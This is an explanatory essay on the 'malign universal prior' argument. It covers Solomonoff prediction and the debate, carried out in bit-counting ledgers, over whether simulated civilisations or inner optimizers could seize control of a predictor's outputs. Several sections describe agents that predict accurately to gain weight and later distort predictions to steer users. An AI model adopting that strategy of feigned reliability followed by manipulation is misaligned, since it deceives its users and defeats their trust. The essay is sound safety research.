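# Goal-directed agents inside powerful predictors

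## What it means for a predictor to contain an agent

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence of data. A weather model does this for tomorrow's rain, and a language model for the next word of a text. Prediction looks like one of the safer uses for a powerful computer, because a predictor only outputs probabilities, and people take any actions based on them.

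In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor could contain agents with aims of their own, and that those agents could manipulate its predictions to serve those aims. His example was the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction that gives some weight to every possible program. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* takes his post as its starting point. Other writers have since extended the argument to predictors that a real computer could run, and to neural networks that learn to predict from large amounts of data.

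A predictor might receive images from a street camera as a long string of bits. Its only task is to give, after each bit, the probability that the next one is a 1. No part of this setup looks capable of wanting anything. If it contains an agent, the agent must have come from whatever the predictor uses to make its forecasts. One well-understood family of predictors uses a set of hypotheses about where the bits come from.

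### Mixtures of hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture starts from a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν is a complete forecaster in its own right: for any string x, it gives a probability ν(x) that the data will begin with x. The mixture attaches a positive weight w(ν) to every hypothesis, with the weights summing to at most 1, and takes the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* interprets the weights as initial degrees of belief. The probability that the next bit after a string x is a 0 is ξ(x0), the probability of x followed by a 0, divided by ξ(x), the probability of x. After each new bit, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave that bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave it a lower one.

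Suppose a predictor mixes two hypotheses, each with a starting weight of 1/2. Under the first, the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. If the data begin 0101, that string had probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/16 under the second, so the weights become 16/17 and 1/17. The mixture then assigns a probability of 33/34, or about 97 per cent, to the next bit being 0. Each hypothesis influences the next forecast in proportion to its current weight, which it can increase only by predicting well.

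Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, can be framed as predicting strings of bits, so a good enough sequence predictor would cover most of what people mean by learning from experience.

### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture whose list leaves out nothing that a computer could calculate. His construction needs a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and writes output bits that it cannot afterwards erase. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The universal prior of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

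M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) counts only minimal programs in this sum, so that adding useless bits to the end of a program does not count it again. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from an equivalent definition, in which M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when each bit of the program is chosen by a fair coin toss.

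Suppose the machine has to continue the string 0101. The example below uses only four programs, and their lengths are invented because real lengths depend on the machine.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Copy out 01010 | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 0 |
| Copy out 01011 | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |
| Print 0101, then 1s for ever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1 |

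Put everything over 32,768. The programs that continue with a 0 have a total weight of 36, and those that continue with a 1 have a total weight of 5. The predictor therefore gives the next bit a probability of 36/41, or about 88 per cent, of being 0. (Dividing by the total of the two is necessary because some programs print 0101 and then print nothing more, so M(01010) and M(01011) can add up to less than M(0101).)

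If the alternation continues for 20 bits, each copying program needs 8 bits of instruction and 21 bits of data, so it has about two millionths of the weight of the program that repeats 01. A program that alternates for 20 bits and then prints 1s has more weight than the copying programs, since it only has to contain the number 20. It has also made no mistakes so far. Programs that have made no mistakes can still predict different next bits, and the universal prior weights them only by length.

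### The guarantee

The main attraction of the universal prior is a limit on how badly it can do. The derivation is short, and it is easiest to follow with the prior written as a mixture. Let K(ν) be the description length of a hypothesis ν: the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on the chosen machine. Give ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so that

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over every distribution that some program can approximate from below. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, examine how this form relates to the sum over programs. The two agree up to a constant factor, which adds at most a fixed number of bits to the result below.

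Suppose that the data really come from a source μ, and that μ is on the list. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the single term for μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

This holds for every string x of every length. Now score the predictor by log loss, which charges it −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that actually came. A bit that had a probability of 1/2 costs 1, and a bit that the predictor was certain of costs nothing. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses over the whole string add up to −log₂ M(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

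−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The term −log₂ μ(x) is the loss of a forecaster who knew the true source from the beginning. The universal prior's total loss therefore exceeds that forecaster's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the camera runs.

If the source has no randomness, the predictor loses at least 1 bit every time it gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most K(μ) times. For random sources, Hutter (2006) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the expected squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities sum to at most K(μ) · ln 2 over all time. With a description length of 1,000 bits, the predictor would miss the true probability by more than 0.1 fewer than 70,000 times in expectation. Hutter also argues that no other reasonable choice of weights improves the bound by more than a constant. The bound limits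 the sum of the errors but not their timing, so it allows a single error on a very important bit.

The derivation assumed that μ was on the list, a condition called realizability. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan gives an example of how this condition can fail. A predictor is sure that every odd-numbered bit is a fair coin toss, but only a third of those bits are 1s. None of its hypotheses has the right frequency, so it loses about 0.08 bits more than necessary on every odd-numbered bit, forever. This is much less of a problem for the universal prior, because its list contains every computable distribution. Hutter calls the remaining assumption, that μ is computable, very weak on the grounds that all valid physical theories can be computed to any desired precision.

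### What the universal prior leaves open

No program can compute the universal prior exactly. Calculating M(0101) would require knowing which programs will ever print 0101, but some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify them. Running all programs in parallel gives estimates that rise towards the true value, but doesn't show how far below it they still are. There are computable substitutes, such as the speed prior, which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. But Neth points out that two computable approximations of the universal prior may never come to agree, however much data they are given.

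The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth illustrates this with a run of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes several more, so zero looks like the natural continuation. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the program that switches to ones is shorter, so the forecast becomes a one.

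The usual reply to concerns about the choice of universal machine is that any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes every description length, and the bound on total loss, by at most the length of that program. The difference becomes negligible with enough data, but before then it can be very large. Hutter counts 100 as a reasonable size for such constants, and 100 bits of description length correspond to a factor of about 10^30 in weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, accordingly treats the universal prior as a collection of priors, one for each machine. A hypothesis, including one that contains agents, can have a short description on one machine and an extremely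 long one on another.

### Consequentialists and malign predictors

Asking whether something in a predictor wants anything requires a sense of "want" that a program could satisfy. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes consequentialist reasoning as choosing a course of action because one expects it to lead to a preferred outcome. A consequentialist in this sense is an agent that forecasts the results of its available actions, prefers some results to others, and chooses accordingly. A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets this definition within the game, without having any feelings about winning.

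Not everything that behaves purposefully is an agent. A program that learned the video game Pong by repeating the movements that won last time may contain no forecasts, and Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. Natural selection also had no model of the future when it shaped animals to reproduce, and it did not adjust when humans began to use birth control.

The agents that matter most for prediction are those that can connect events in different domains, as a person does when they win a chess tournament to spend the prize money on something else. Such an agent could connect a bit in a forecast with what the forecast's reader will then do. A consequentialist in the sense used here can have any aims, including terrible ones. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the claim that certain normative properties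 depend only on consequences.

A prior or predictor is malign if agents with aims foreign to its user partly control its predictions. Xu uses the word in roughly this way, worrying that beings with values other than ours might control a non-trivial fraction of a prediction. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, refers to adversarial subagents inside the universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a stricter test, under which the predictor must assign a higher probability to a foreign agent simulating its observations than to those observations coming from the real world.

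On the looser definition, malignity comes in degrees. If foreign agents control hypotheses with 5 per cent of a mixture's weight, they can move the probability of the next bit by at most 5 percentage points. If they control 90 per cent, they largely determine it. Under this definition, a predictor can also be inaccurate, or contain agents that do not steer its predictions, without being malign.

### Simulated agents, inner optimizers and characters

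People who discuss agents inside predictors may mean an agent that a hypothesis simulates, an inner optimizer that does the predicting, or a character whose words the predictor predicts. Arguments about one often don't hold for the others.

Some hypotheses contain simulated agents because they are programs that compute whole worlds. The camera's owners hope that one of these programs, the intended generator, will win. It models the street and its surroundings and outputs what reaches the lens. The people in the model have aims. For example, a woman crossing the road wants to catch her bus. A good forecast of the pictures depends on her aim, but she is not trying to influence any forecast.

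Christiano describes a very different simulated agent in a comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A long-lived civilization discovers that its physics amounts to a tiny Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with perhaps 22 states. Its members come to suspect that they exist only inside someone else's calculation of a universal prior. They devote a small part of their resources to controlling the places in their world where the program might read its output. They would be trying to change the forecast by acting on their own world.

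An inner optimizer is a process that searches for ways to reach a goal, and it arises because an outer process, such as training, was itself searching for something that works. It does not need a simulated world around it. Evolution is the familiar example. Arbital notes that natural selection optimized so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly. Similarly, the camera's owners might test millions of candidate programs and keep the one with the best score. That program might be a planner, which chooses each calculation by what it expects the calculation to achieve. The planner produces the forecasts itself, so its output bits are its actions. If it has a goal other than accuracy, it can choose those bits to serve that goal.

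A character is part of what the predictor predicts. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room and then produces a string of bits, which others try to obtain in advance by using a predictor. If her string argues for some conclusion, an accurate prediction will contain the same argument. The predictor must then represent her planning somewhere, as Arbital says of any system that imitates a planning human. But it need not share her aims or use them to decide what to output, because it can represent them as facts about her.

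Whether a character is also a simulated agent depends on how the predictor produces its answer. A predictor that has learned the person's opinions and turns of phrase contains only a character. If it instead computes her brain cell by cell, it also contains a simulated agent, just as the intended generator contains the woman who wants to catch her bus.

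## The argument that the universal prior is dominated by simulated civilisations

Christiano's civilization, whose members try to control the places where a program might read its output from their world, belongs to a longer argument. The conclusion is that when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, civilizations of this kind may control most of the prediction. The argument in his 2016 post runs roughly as follows:

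1. Very short programs can compute large universes with simple laws. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably do this.
2. Life appears in some of these universes and spreads, until agents with preferences control much of what happens there.
3. Some civilizations discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe contributes to the universal prior. They work out where a short program would be most likely to read bits from their world.
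4. In those places they write accurate predictions of the data that users of the universal prior will see. Programs that read from those places gain weight as the data come in.
5. When a prediction matters enough to them, they distort it.

The first two steps rely on the universal prior not penalising programs for running time. A program can compute billions of years of history before it outputs its first bit, and the instruction to wait that long adds little to the program's length, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

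The third step works only if the civilization has a motive. People act on predictions, so a civilization that controls a prediction can affect what happens in another universe. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives the example of a user who asks which computer program to write and run next. A civilization could answer with a program that serves its own values, or even one that recreates its members. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth suggests that the civilization might want this influence because its members care about all computable universes.

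Christiano thought it plausible that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, these civilizations start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. A billionth corresponds to only 30 bits of description length, and a program that finds one camera in a whole universe probably needs many more bits than that.

### Why the shortest program may take a detour

A program that models our universe directly can be longer than one that models another universe whose inhabitants model ours. Xu shows why with an invented programming language, python^10, which is ordinary Python except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row.

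Printing "Hello, world!" in the obvious way takes 67 characters, because each of the five letters in the command "print" appears ten times. But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can write the four letters of "exec" ten times each and put the ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. That version takes 66 characters.

A longer program, with 1,000 letters and digits, needs at least 10,000 characters if written directly in python^10, but only a little over 1,000 if run through exec. So for nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is an ordinary Python program in a wrapper. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, these shortest programs would not have them.

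Xu then considers a program that predicts what a person will type next. It could model the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. Modelling the universe takes far more computation, but the program may be shorter, since the universe's starting conditions are probably simpler than the present state of the Earth. The program would still need a long instruction for finding the person and reading what they type.

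Another program could model a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out what the person types. If that universe is simple and its inhabitants find the person themselves, this might be the shortest program. It would simulate our universe indirectly, just as the python^10 program produces its result through exec.

### The ledger in bits

The universal prior weights programs only by length, so the intended generator has no special status among the programs that output the same data. The argument therefore depends only on whether, for some data, a world in which someone decides to predict that data takes fewer bits to describe than the intended generator. If so, programs containing such agents have most of the weight.

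Christiano argues that a program can produce agents that target the street camera without its text describing the agents or the camera. The text contains the laws of a universe that can support life, which the intended generator also contains. Agents arise from those laws and choose their own targets. This is his reply to the objection that the premise is impossible because the program would need a description of the agent on top of the camera description that the intended generator also needs.

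A civilization's choice of target still reduces its weight in the prior, because it might have chosen a different one. Let x be the data so far, and let the intended generator μ have a description length of I bits, so that it contributes 2^(−I) · μ(x) to the universal prior. Suppose a rival program of R bits produces a civilization that writes predictions where the program reads them. Suppose also that this civilization divides its efforts among many possible targets, giving a share t to our camera, and that it predicts the camera as well as μ does. The rival then contributes at least 2^(−R) · t · μ(x).

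The factor μ(x), which reflects any real randomness in the pictures, appears in both expressions and cancels. The rival's weight divided by the intended generator's is therefore at least

2^(I − R − log₂(1/t))

Giving the camera a share t is equivalent to adding log₂(1/t) bits to the rival's length. The figures below are all invented except the 7 bits, which follow from a 1 per cent chance that the inhabitants try to influence the universal prior.

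| Cost in bits | Intended generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of a universe | 300 | 300 |
| Where and how to read the output | 300 | 120 |
| Inhabitants try to influence the prior | 0 | 7 |
| Inhabitants choose this camera | 0 | 133 |
| Total | 600 | 560 |

The values in the first row are equal because the rival could use the same physics as the intended generator. The rival could also use any simpler physics that supports life, so treating the values as equal is a cautious assumption.

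The rival gains its advantage in the second row. The intended generator has to find the Earth among all the planets, find one camera on it at the right time, and turn that camera's physical state into bits. A rival can read from somewhere much easier to describe. If its universe is a grid of cells, for instance, it might read one particular cell at regular intervals. Both programs need to know when to start reading, so a late start counts against both. The figure of 120 bits assumes that the inhabitants can identify and control such a place, which critics dispute.

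The third row converts a probability into bits. Suppose 100 programs of equal length each produce a civilization, and only one of those civilizations tries to influence the universal prior. Its program has a hundredth of the group's weight, so the penalty is log₂(100), or about 7 bits. A chance of 1 in 1,000 would give a penalty of about 10 bits.

With these figures, the rival is 40 bits shorter than the intended generator and has about a trillion times its weight. When the gap is large, even big reductions in the rival's weight barely change the prediction. In Christiano's example, civilizations with 1,000 times the intended generator's weight hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and they would still hold 99.8 per cent if their weight fell by half. A few dozen bits on any row can reverse the result if the gap is small.

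### The anthropic update

The last row of the ledger is 133 bits because the civilization is choosing among about 10^40 strings of data. It would have far more to choose from if it treated every string alike. In Christiano's example, one string in a quadrillion is important enough to influence. By ignoring the others, a civilization can give each important string 10^15 times as much probability, which saves log₂(10^15), or about 50 bits.

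In the ledger, this saving would be enough to decide the outcome. Without it, the rival would need 610 bits and have about a thousandth of the intended generator's weight. The intended generator cannot make a similar saving, because a camera that a robot uses for its decisions is no simpler to describe than any other object on Earth. Christiano pointed this out when a commenter suggested that important data must have a simple source.

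This advantage is called the anthropic update, and it has a second part. A civilization can concentrate on users whose choice of universal machine gives its universe a short description, since it would have little influence over the others anyway. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in 1,000 is important, the civilization saves another 10 bits. It gives up accuracy on all the other data, but it had no reason to predict them well.

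A user could try to remove the second part of the advantage by making the choice of machine hard to foresee. Xu suggests basing it on very precise historical data, which would take another universe's inhabitants a great deal of computation to simulate. This would not work against a civilization with enough computing power to do so, and civilizations that coordinated might also get around it.

Christiano also argued that the civilizations' share of the weight should increase as data come in. Let q be the distribution of the strings that people feed into the universal prior when they make important decisions. Suppose that the civilizations start with weight w and predict according to q. After the data x, their share of the total weight is

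w · q(x) / M(x)

If the strings come from q, the average of log₂(q(x)/M(x)) cannot be negative, because no forecaster has a lower expected log loss than one who uses the true distribution. So as long as they keep predicting according to q, the logarithm of their share is, on average, at least its starting value.

That average covers every important use of the prior. For one particular camera, the intended generator does better at first, because a forecaster using q has to work out which camera the data come from. The forecaster's extra loss is at most log₂(1/t) bits, where t is the share that q gives to that camera. This is the same number of bits needed to choose the target. The argument about averages therefore can't show that the civilizations will win in any particular case, which still depends on the totals in the ledger.

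The argument is also much weaker for unimportant data. A commenter on Xu's post gave the example of using the universal prior to test a random number generator on 64-bit strings. A distant civilization would have little apparent reason to influence that test.

### Xu's estimates

Nobody knows the real figures, but Xu makes rough guesses using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programs for the Game of Life take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the shortest because he thinks civilizations will concentrate on users whose machines suit them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

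The guess for the starting pattern is probably the weakest. Xu's reference points are a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and a pattern of 12 cells that copies itself under slightly different rules. Neither is anything like intelligent life, and he says he is not an expert on the subject.

Xu guesses that the data behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. They would reveal that someone was using the universal prior, that the decision was important, and which universal machine the person had chosen. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with a civilization in it takes at most 1,000 bytes, so he concludes that almost a million bytes are left to specify a civilization that wants to influence this particular decision.

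Commenters on Xu's post objected that the rival should be compared with the intended generator, which may be much shorter than the data. Xu replied that the megabyte was meant as the length of the shortest description of the data. But another commenter pointed out that the complexity of the Earth and of the decision would also appear in the civilization's choice of target. Most of the megabyte would then count against both programs, and the civilization's only remaining advantage would be the anthropic update.

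The second objection seems right. In the invented ledger, the rival wins because its inhabitants can choose the camera using 133 bits, while the intended generator needs 600 bits to describe the camera's data. The 467 bits saved exceed the 427 bits in the rival's other three rows. A real civilization would also have to save more bits on the camera than the rest of its description uses, and Xu's figures do not show that one could. The two parts of the anthropic update that he quantifies save 30 to 40 bits, while his lowest figure for the universe is 10 bytes, or 80 bits.

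These figures don't show that a civilization would fail the test, either, because they leave out the saving from ignoring the computable strings that nobody would ever use for a decision. That saving may be much larger than the others, but there is no good estimate of it.

### Whether anyone would try

The ledger allows 7 bits for the chance that a civilization tries to influence the universal prior. One reason to lower this estimate is that the civilization would have to simulate many other universes to learn how their inhabitants use the prior, and it could use that computing power for other things it values. Xu replies that the computing power needed is largely fixed, so the amount needed per universe falls as the civilization influences more of them.

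Civilizations with opposing aims might also cancel each other out. This is less likely if one universe is much simpler than the rest, because its weight would then far exceed theirs. Xu suggests that even 100 equally influential civilizations could avoid a stalemate if each acted with a probability of 1 per cent. Each would then get about a hundredth of the available resources in expectation, which might still be worth having.

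Another difficulty is that no program can compute the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that simulated beings therefore can't use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who strictly uses it. So it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where people use it.

Christiano has said he has in mind people or machines that reason about the universal prior and act on their best guesses about it. A civilization would then need to predict those guesses. But these reasoners would be thinking about the civilization without running it, so its members would have to believe that their choices are connected to the conclusions of someone who is only thinking about them. Christiano accepts that if few agents reason this way, an attempt to influence the prior becomes less likely, and that if none do, the argument fails.

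The rival would stay ahead even if there were much more doubt about motives. Its lead is 40 bits when the chance of an attempt is 1 in 100, and that chance would have to fall to about 1 in 10^14 before the intended generator caught up. However, nobody gains by manipulating the universal prior if everyone who understands the argument refuses to use that prior. Xu notes that this reasoning would fail if some users did not know about the problem or could not coordinate to avoid the prior.

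### Whether a malign program must be longer

A program that predicts correctly for a while and then misleads seems to need more instructions than one that just predicts correctly. If so, every malign program would have a shorter honest counterpart, which the prior would weight more heavily.

This is true of some programs, such as the earlier one that alternates for 20 bits and then prints 1s. Deleting its instruction to switch leaves a shorter program that alternates forever.

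Xu replies that a program containing a civilisation has no such instruction to delete. The program specifies some physical laws, a starting state and a place to read from. The civilisation predicts well because it wants influence, and it later misleads the user for the same reason. The same program text produces both behaviours, so the switch does not make the program longer.

The change may still reduce the program's weight, because some civilizations might go on predicting accurately forever. Christiano expects a fraction of them to do so. If only one in 32 eventually distorted its predictions, the malign programs' lead in the ledger would fall by 5 bits, from 40 to 35. Xu's reply shows that a malign program need not be longer than an honest one of the same kind, but not that it is shorter than the intended generator.

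### A program that makes the update without agents

A program might be able to calculate the anthropic update without simulating anyone. It would select strings according to the user's own prior, but only those on which important decisions depend. It would have the same advantage over the intended generator that a simulated civilization has, but it would contain no agents who might later distort the predictions. If it were much shorter than the programs that simulate civilizations, the universal prior would make its important predictions in a very strange way, but the civilizations would have little control over them.

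Christiano anticipated this objection in 2016. To make the update directly, a program has to contain a description of the universal prior that the user has chosen. He argued that on a simple machine, even a basic program for interpreting other programs is much longer than the descriptions of the simplest universes. The updating program also has to define what makes a prediction important, which may take many bits.

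A critic who debated the argument with Christiano replied that civilizations face the same kind of overhead, because they also have to carry out the calculation using whatever their physics provides. The critic added that a universe in which a simple computation arises by itself may be no rarer than one in which life does. The critic gave guesses for each part of the two routes, and a range for where the estimate might end up after another hour of thought.

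| What the program needs | Guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilization guesses correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to output predictions that include the anthropic update | 15 | 8–35 |
| It later decides to distort them | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the civilization | 96 | |
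| Direct program, with no agents | 30 | 18–100 |

Specifying a particular camera takes the same number of bits on both routes, so it drops out of the comparison, which makes the result close to all or nothing. If the civilizations have the shorter route, they dominate every important prediction. If the direct program is shorter by 66 bits, they have almost no influence over any of them.

Christiano thought the last two guesses for the civilization were surprisingly high, though defensible. Together they come to 20 bits, which means only about one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior and then distort its predictions.

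His main reply was that the table compares unlike things. The direct program searches through possible worlds for important predictions, while the other program simulates one world and depends on its civilization guessing correctly where to write. He proposed comparing the direct program with one that searches through possible worlds for signals that civilizations have deliberately set up. Such a program would replace the first three rows of the table, which make up 76 of the 96 bits. It would also avoid most of the fourth, since such signals would exist mainly where civilizations were already trying to influence the prior.

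Christiano thought it extremely likely that deliberate signals would be easier to specify than important predictions. The critic accepted that searching for deliberate signals would save a significant number of bits, but thought the program would also need rules for combining the signals and turning them into a string. The critic's first guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, close enough that either could be easier to specify. Christiano and the critic did not agree on which was easier.

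## Whether simulated agents could find and control the predictor's output

In the invented tally, reading the output took 120 bits for the rival program and 300 bits for the intended generator. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the civilization inside the rival program can identify the program's output channel and control what appears there. The channel consists of the place in the civilization's world that the program reads and the rule that turns what is there into bits. Critics have attacked this assumption more than any other part of the argument. Some doubt that the inhabitants could know where the channel is, others that they could calculate what to write in it, and others that they would bother.

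### A tape that the inhabitants cannot see

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, made the case about knowledge in 2021. He modeled each program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The simulated world exists on the work tapes, which the machine both reads and writes. Random bits come in on an input tape, and the output goes onto a separate tape that the machine writes to but never reads.

The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing written there can affect the simulated world. The inhabitants could learn all the physics of their world and still have no evidence about what the machine has written. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0 there and simulates the same world on its work tapes.

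In Cohen's example, a machine has 10 internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, and each tape has a 0 or a 1 at the current position. The machine can therefore be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations. In each situation it writes a 0 to the output, writes a 1 or writes nothing, so there are 3^80 (about 10^38) possible output rules. Even inhabitants who knew every other instruction would have to treat these rules as equally likely, leaving them with log₂(3^80) ≈ 127 bits of uncertainty.

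The simulated agents might discover that state 7 governs the large-scale structure of their world, and build a beacon that depends on it. But the machine's instructions for the output tape are independent of those for the work tapes, so the importance of state 7 in their world is no evidence that the machine writes anything to the output tape in that state. Cohen argued that intelligence and effort cannot improve a guess among equally likely options.

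Cohen allowed that the inhabitants could infer one thing: if they exist only because someone is using their machine to predict data, its output must have matched those data so far. He thought this should discourage them from tampering with the output. A machine that still has a lot of weight is probably among the shortest that produce the data. If its output depended only on a simple part of their world, a shorter machine could probably produce the same bits. So the output probably depends on the most complicated features of their society, which are hard to change. Their safest policy would be to carry on as normal, because one wrong bit would end the simulation.

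The step about simple corners holds only if nobody tampers with them. If a civilization writes out a camera's data in one corner of its world, that corner becomes as complicated as the camera's pictures, and a machine that left out the civilization would not produce that data.

### Comparing the beacon with the camera

Christiano's main reply was that none of the 3^80 rules would record a camera on Earth either. The camera's pictures end up as magnetized patches on a disk, on a planet moving through space. A rule that finds those patches and reads them in order needs many extra machine states, which the intended generator must also include. The comparison depends on how many of the possible extensions to the machine read the camera and how many read something a civilization can control.

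He illustrated this with made-up figures. Perhaps one extension in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilization that encodes data in such events will almost certainly have picked the wrong channel, but it still has a 400-bit advantage over the camera.

In the Game of Life, the camera's disk would be a scattered and shifting pattern of cells. A civilization could instead write the same data into one cell over successive time steps. It could also write near the spot where the starting pattern lay. Christiano expected more programs to read from there than from a typical distant spot. He challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule for reading a camera that was simpler than every rule a civilization could exploit.

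A civilization can also use many channels at once. Suppose it could control 1,000 channels, each holding a 2^(−130) share of the possible extensions. The rival would need 130 bits if the civilization wrote to one channel, but only about 120 if it wrote to all 1,000, because their shares add up. The camera's owners do nothing like this, because they built the camera without thinking about what machine might be computing their world.

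Cohen then asked about inhabitants who care only that the next output bit is a 1. If they know nothing about how the machine turns events into bits, every action seems to have the same expected value. Christiano answered with an example in which the inhabitants take the camera's data so far, x, add a 1, and send the result out as a stream of photons, with one frequency for each symbol. A program that swaps the two frequencies when decoding outputs x with every bit flipped. Its output mismatches the camera's data from the first bit, so it loses its weight long before the bit that matters. The programs that survive decode the stream correctly and output a 1 next.

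This answers the strongest version of Cohen's objection. As Christiano accepted, the symmetry between 0 and 1 prevents a civilization from making outputs in general more likely to start with a 1, but it doesn't prevent the civilization from influencing the bit that follows a long string it already knows.

Timing is a more serious restriction. Many output rules will have produced a great many bits before any civilization exists, and nobody can revise those bits. A civilization can only use rules that start very late, or that wait for some condition that never arises naturally. Wyeth credits the alignment researcher Abram Demski with noticing that a very late starting time may take many bits to specify. A civilization could reduce that number by waiting for a time with a short description. A rule could instead wait for intelligent life, but it would have to define intelligence, and a program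 with that definition could probably use it to find the camera's owners directly, without a second universe.

Christiano also named two advantages for the camera. It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting things, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" would more easily find the camera. He thought both effects were tiny compared with the civilization's advantage from trying.

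### Acting on a guess

Cohen accepted that some output rules need fewer extra states than others, but he objected to how Christiano counted bits. Christiano based the number of bits for a choice on its probability, and Cohen thought this treated uncertain agents as if they tossed a coin and then believed the result.

Cohen's counterexample was a choice between two levers. One always pays 0.9, and the other pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible player pulls the first lever every time, rather than tossing a coin and, on heads, acting as if the second lever were certain to pay 1. The risky choice can't be specified with 1 bit, because a sensible player never makes it. In the same way, a civilization that gives 1 per cent of its concern to other universes need not have a 1 per cent chance of devoting itself to them. Cohen concluded that if the argument has to override sensible behaviour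 at every step, the agents' goals contribute very little to the result.

Christiano replied that choosing at random is only one available strategy, and that a civilization that wanted influence would choose the best one. Let pᵢ be the share of programs that read channel i. A civilization that picks each channel i with probability pᵢ matches the program's channel with probability Σpᵢ². If it always picks the most likely channel, its probability of a match is the largest pᵢ, which is never smaller than Σpᵢ².

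Whether even the best guess is worth acting on depends on which question the inhabitants ask. In Christiano's example, only one extension in 2^600 reads the high-energy events, so inhabitants who ask which machine they live in will conclude that their beacon almost certainly does nothing. They will reach a different conclusion if they ask what a user who has seen the camera's data will predict. That user gives no weight to machines whose output failed to match the data. Among the remaining machines, those that read the beacon outweigh those that read the camera by 2^400 to 1, so the beacon determines the forecast.

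Cohen argued that these two ways of thinking are equivalent. This holds for the probability that an output has some property, but a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny. The lever example is still relevant because the inhabitants must care enough about effects in the user's world to devote resources to the beacon.

Not knowing the output channel therefore adds to the rival's description length but doesn't make control impossible. The earlier table of guesses lists this increase as 40 bits. Christiano accepted that his argument would fail if the camera's channel were more probable than the best one a civilization could control. He thought that very unlikely, but neither he nor Cohen calculated the two probabilities for any actual universe.

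### Simulating the user

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem. Since no program can compute the universal prior, any user whom a civilization could simulate must be using an approximation. The civilization would need to influence that approximation, and influencing the real prior doesn't guarantee this.

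A second difficulty arises even if the approximation includes the civilization's own program. The civilization would have to simulate a universe containing the user, whose predictor runs many programs, including the one that computes the civilization's world. It would therefore be simulating itself, along with many unrelated galaxies and programs. Suppose this makes the inner copy run 1,000 times slower than the original. If the user's predictor reads a bit from the inner copy in the copy's billionth year, the original doesn't see this until its own trillionth year. By then the original's billionth year is long past, so it can no longer choose what to write in that year.

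nostalgebraist suggested a partial way round this. The civilization could infer that a channel which the predictor had used once would be used again. But to choose which message it wanted to send, it would have to forecast the user's world far beyond the point that its simulation had reached.

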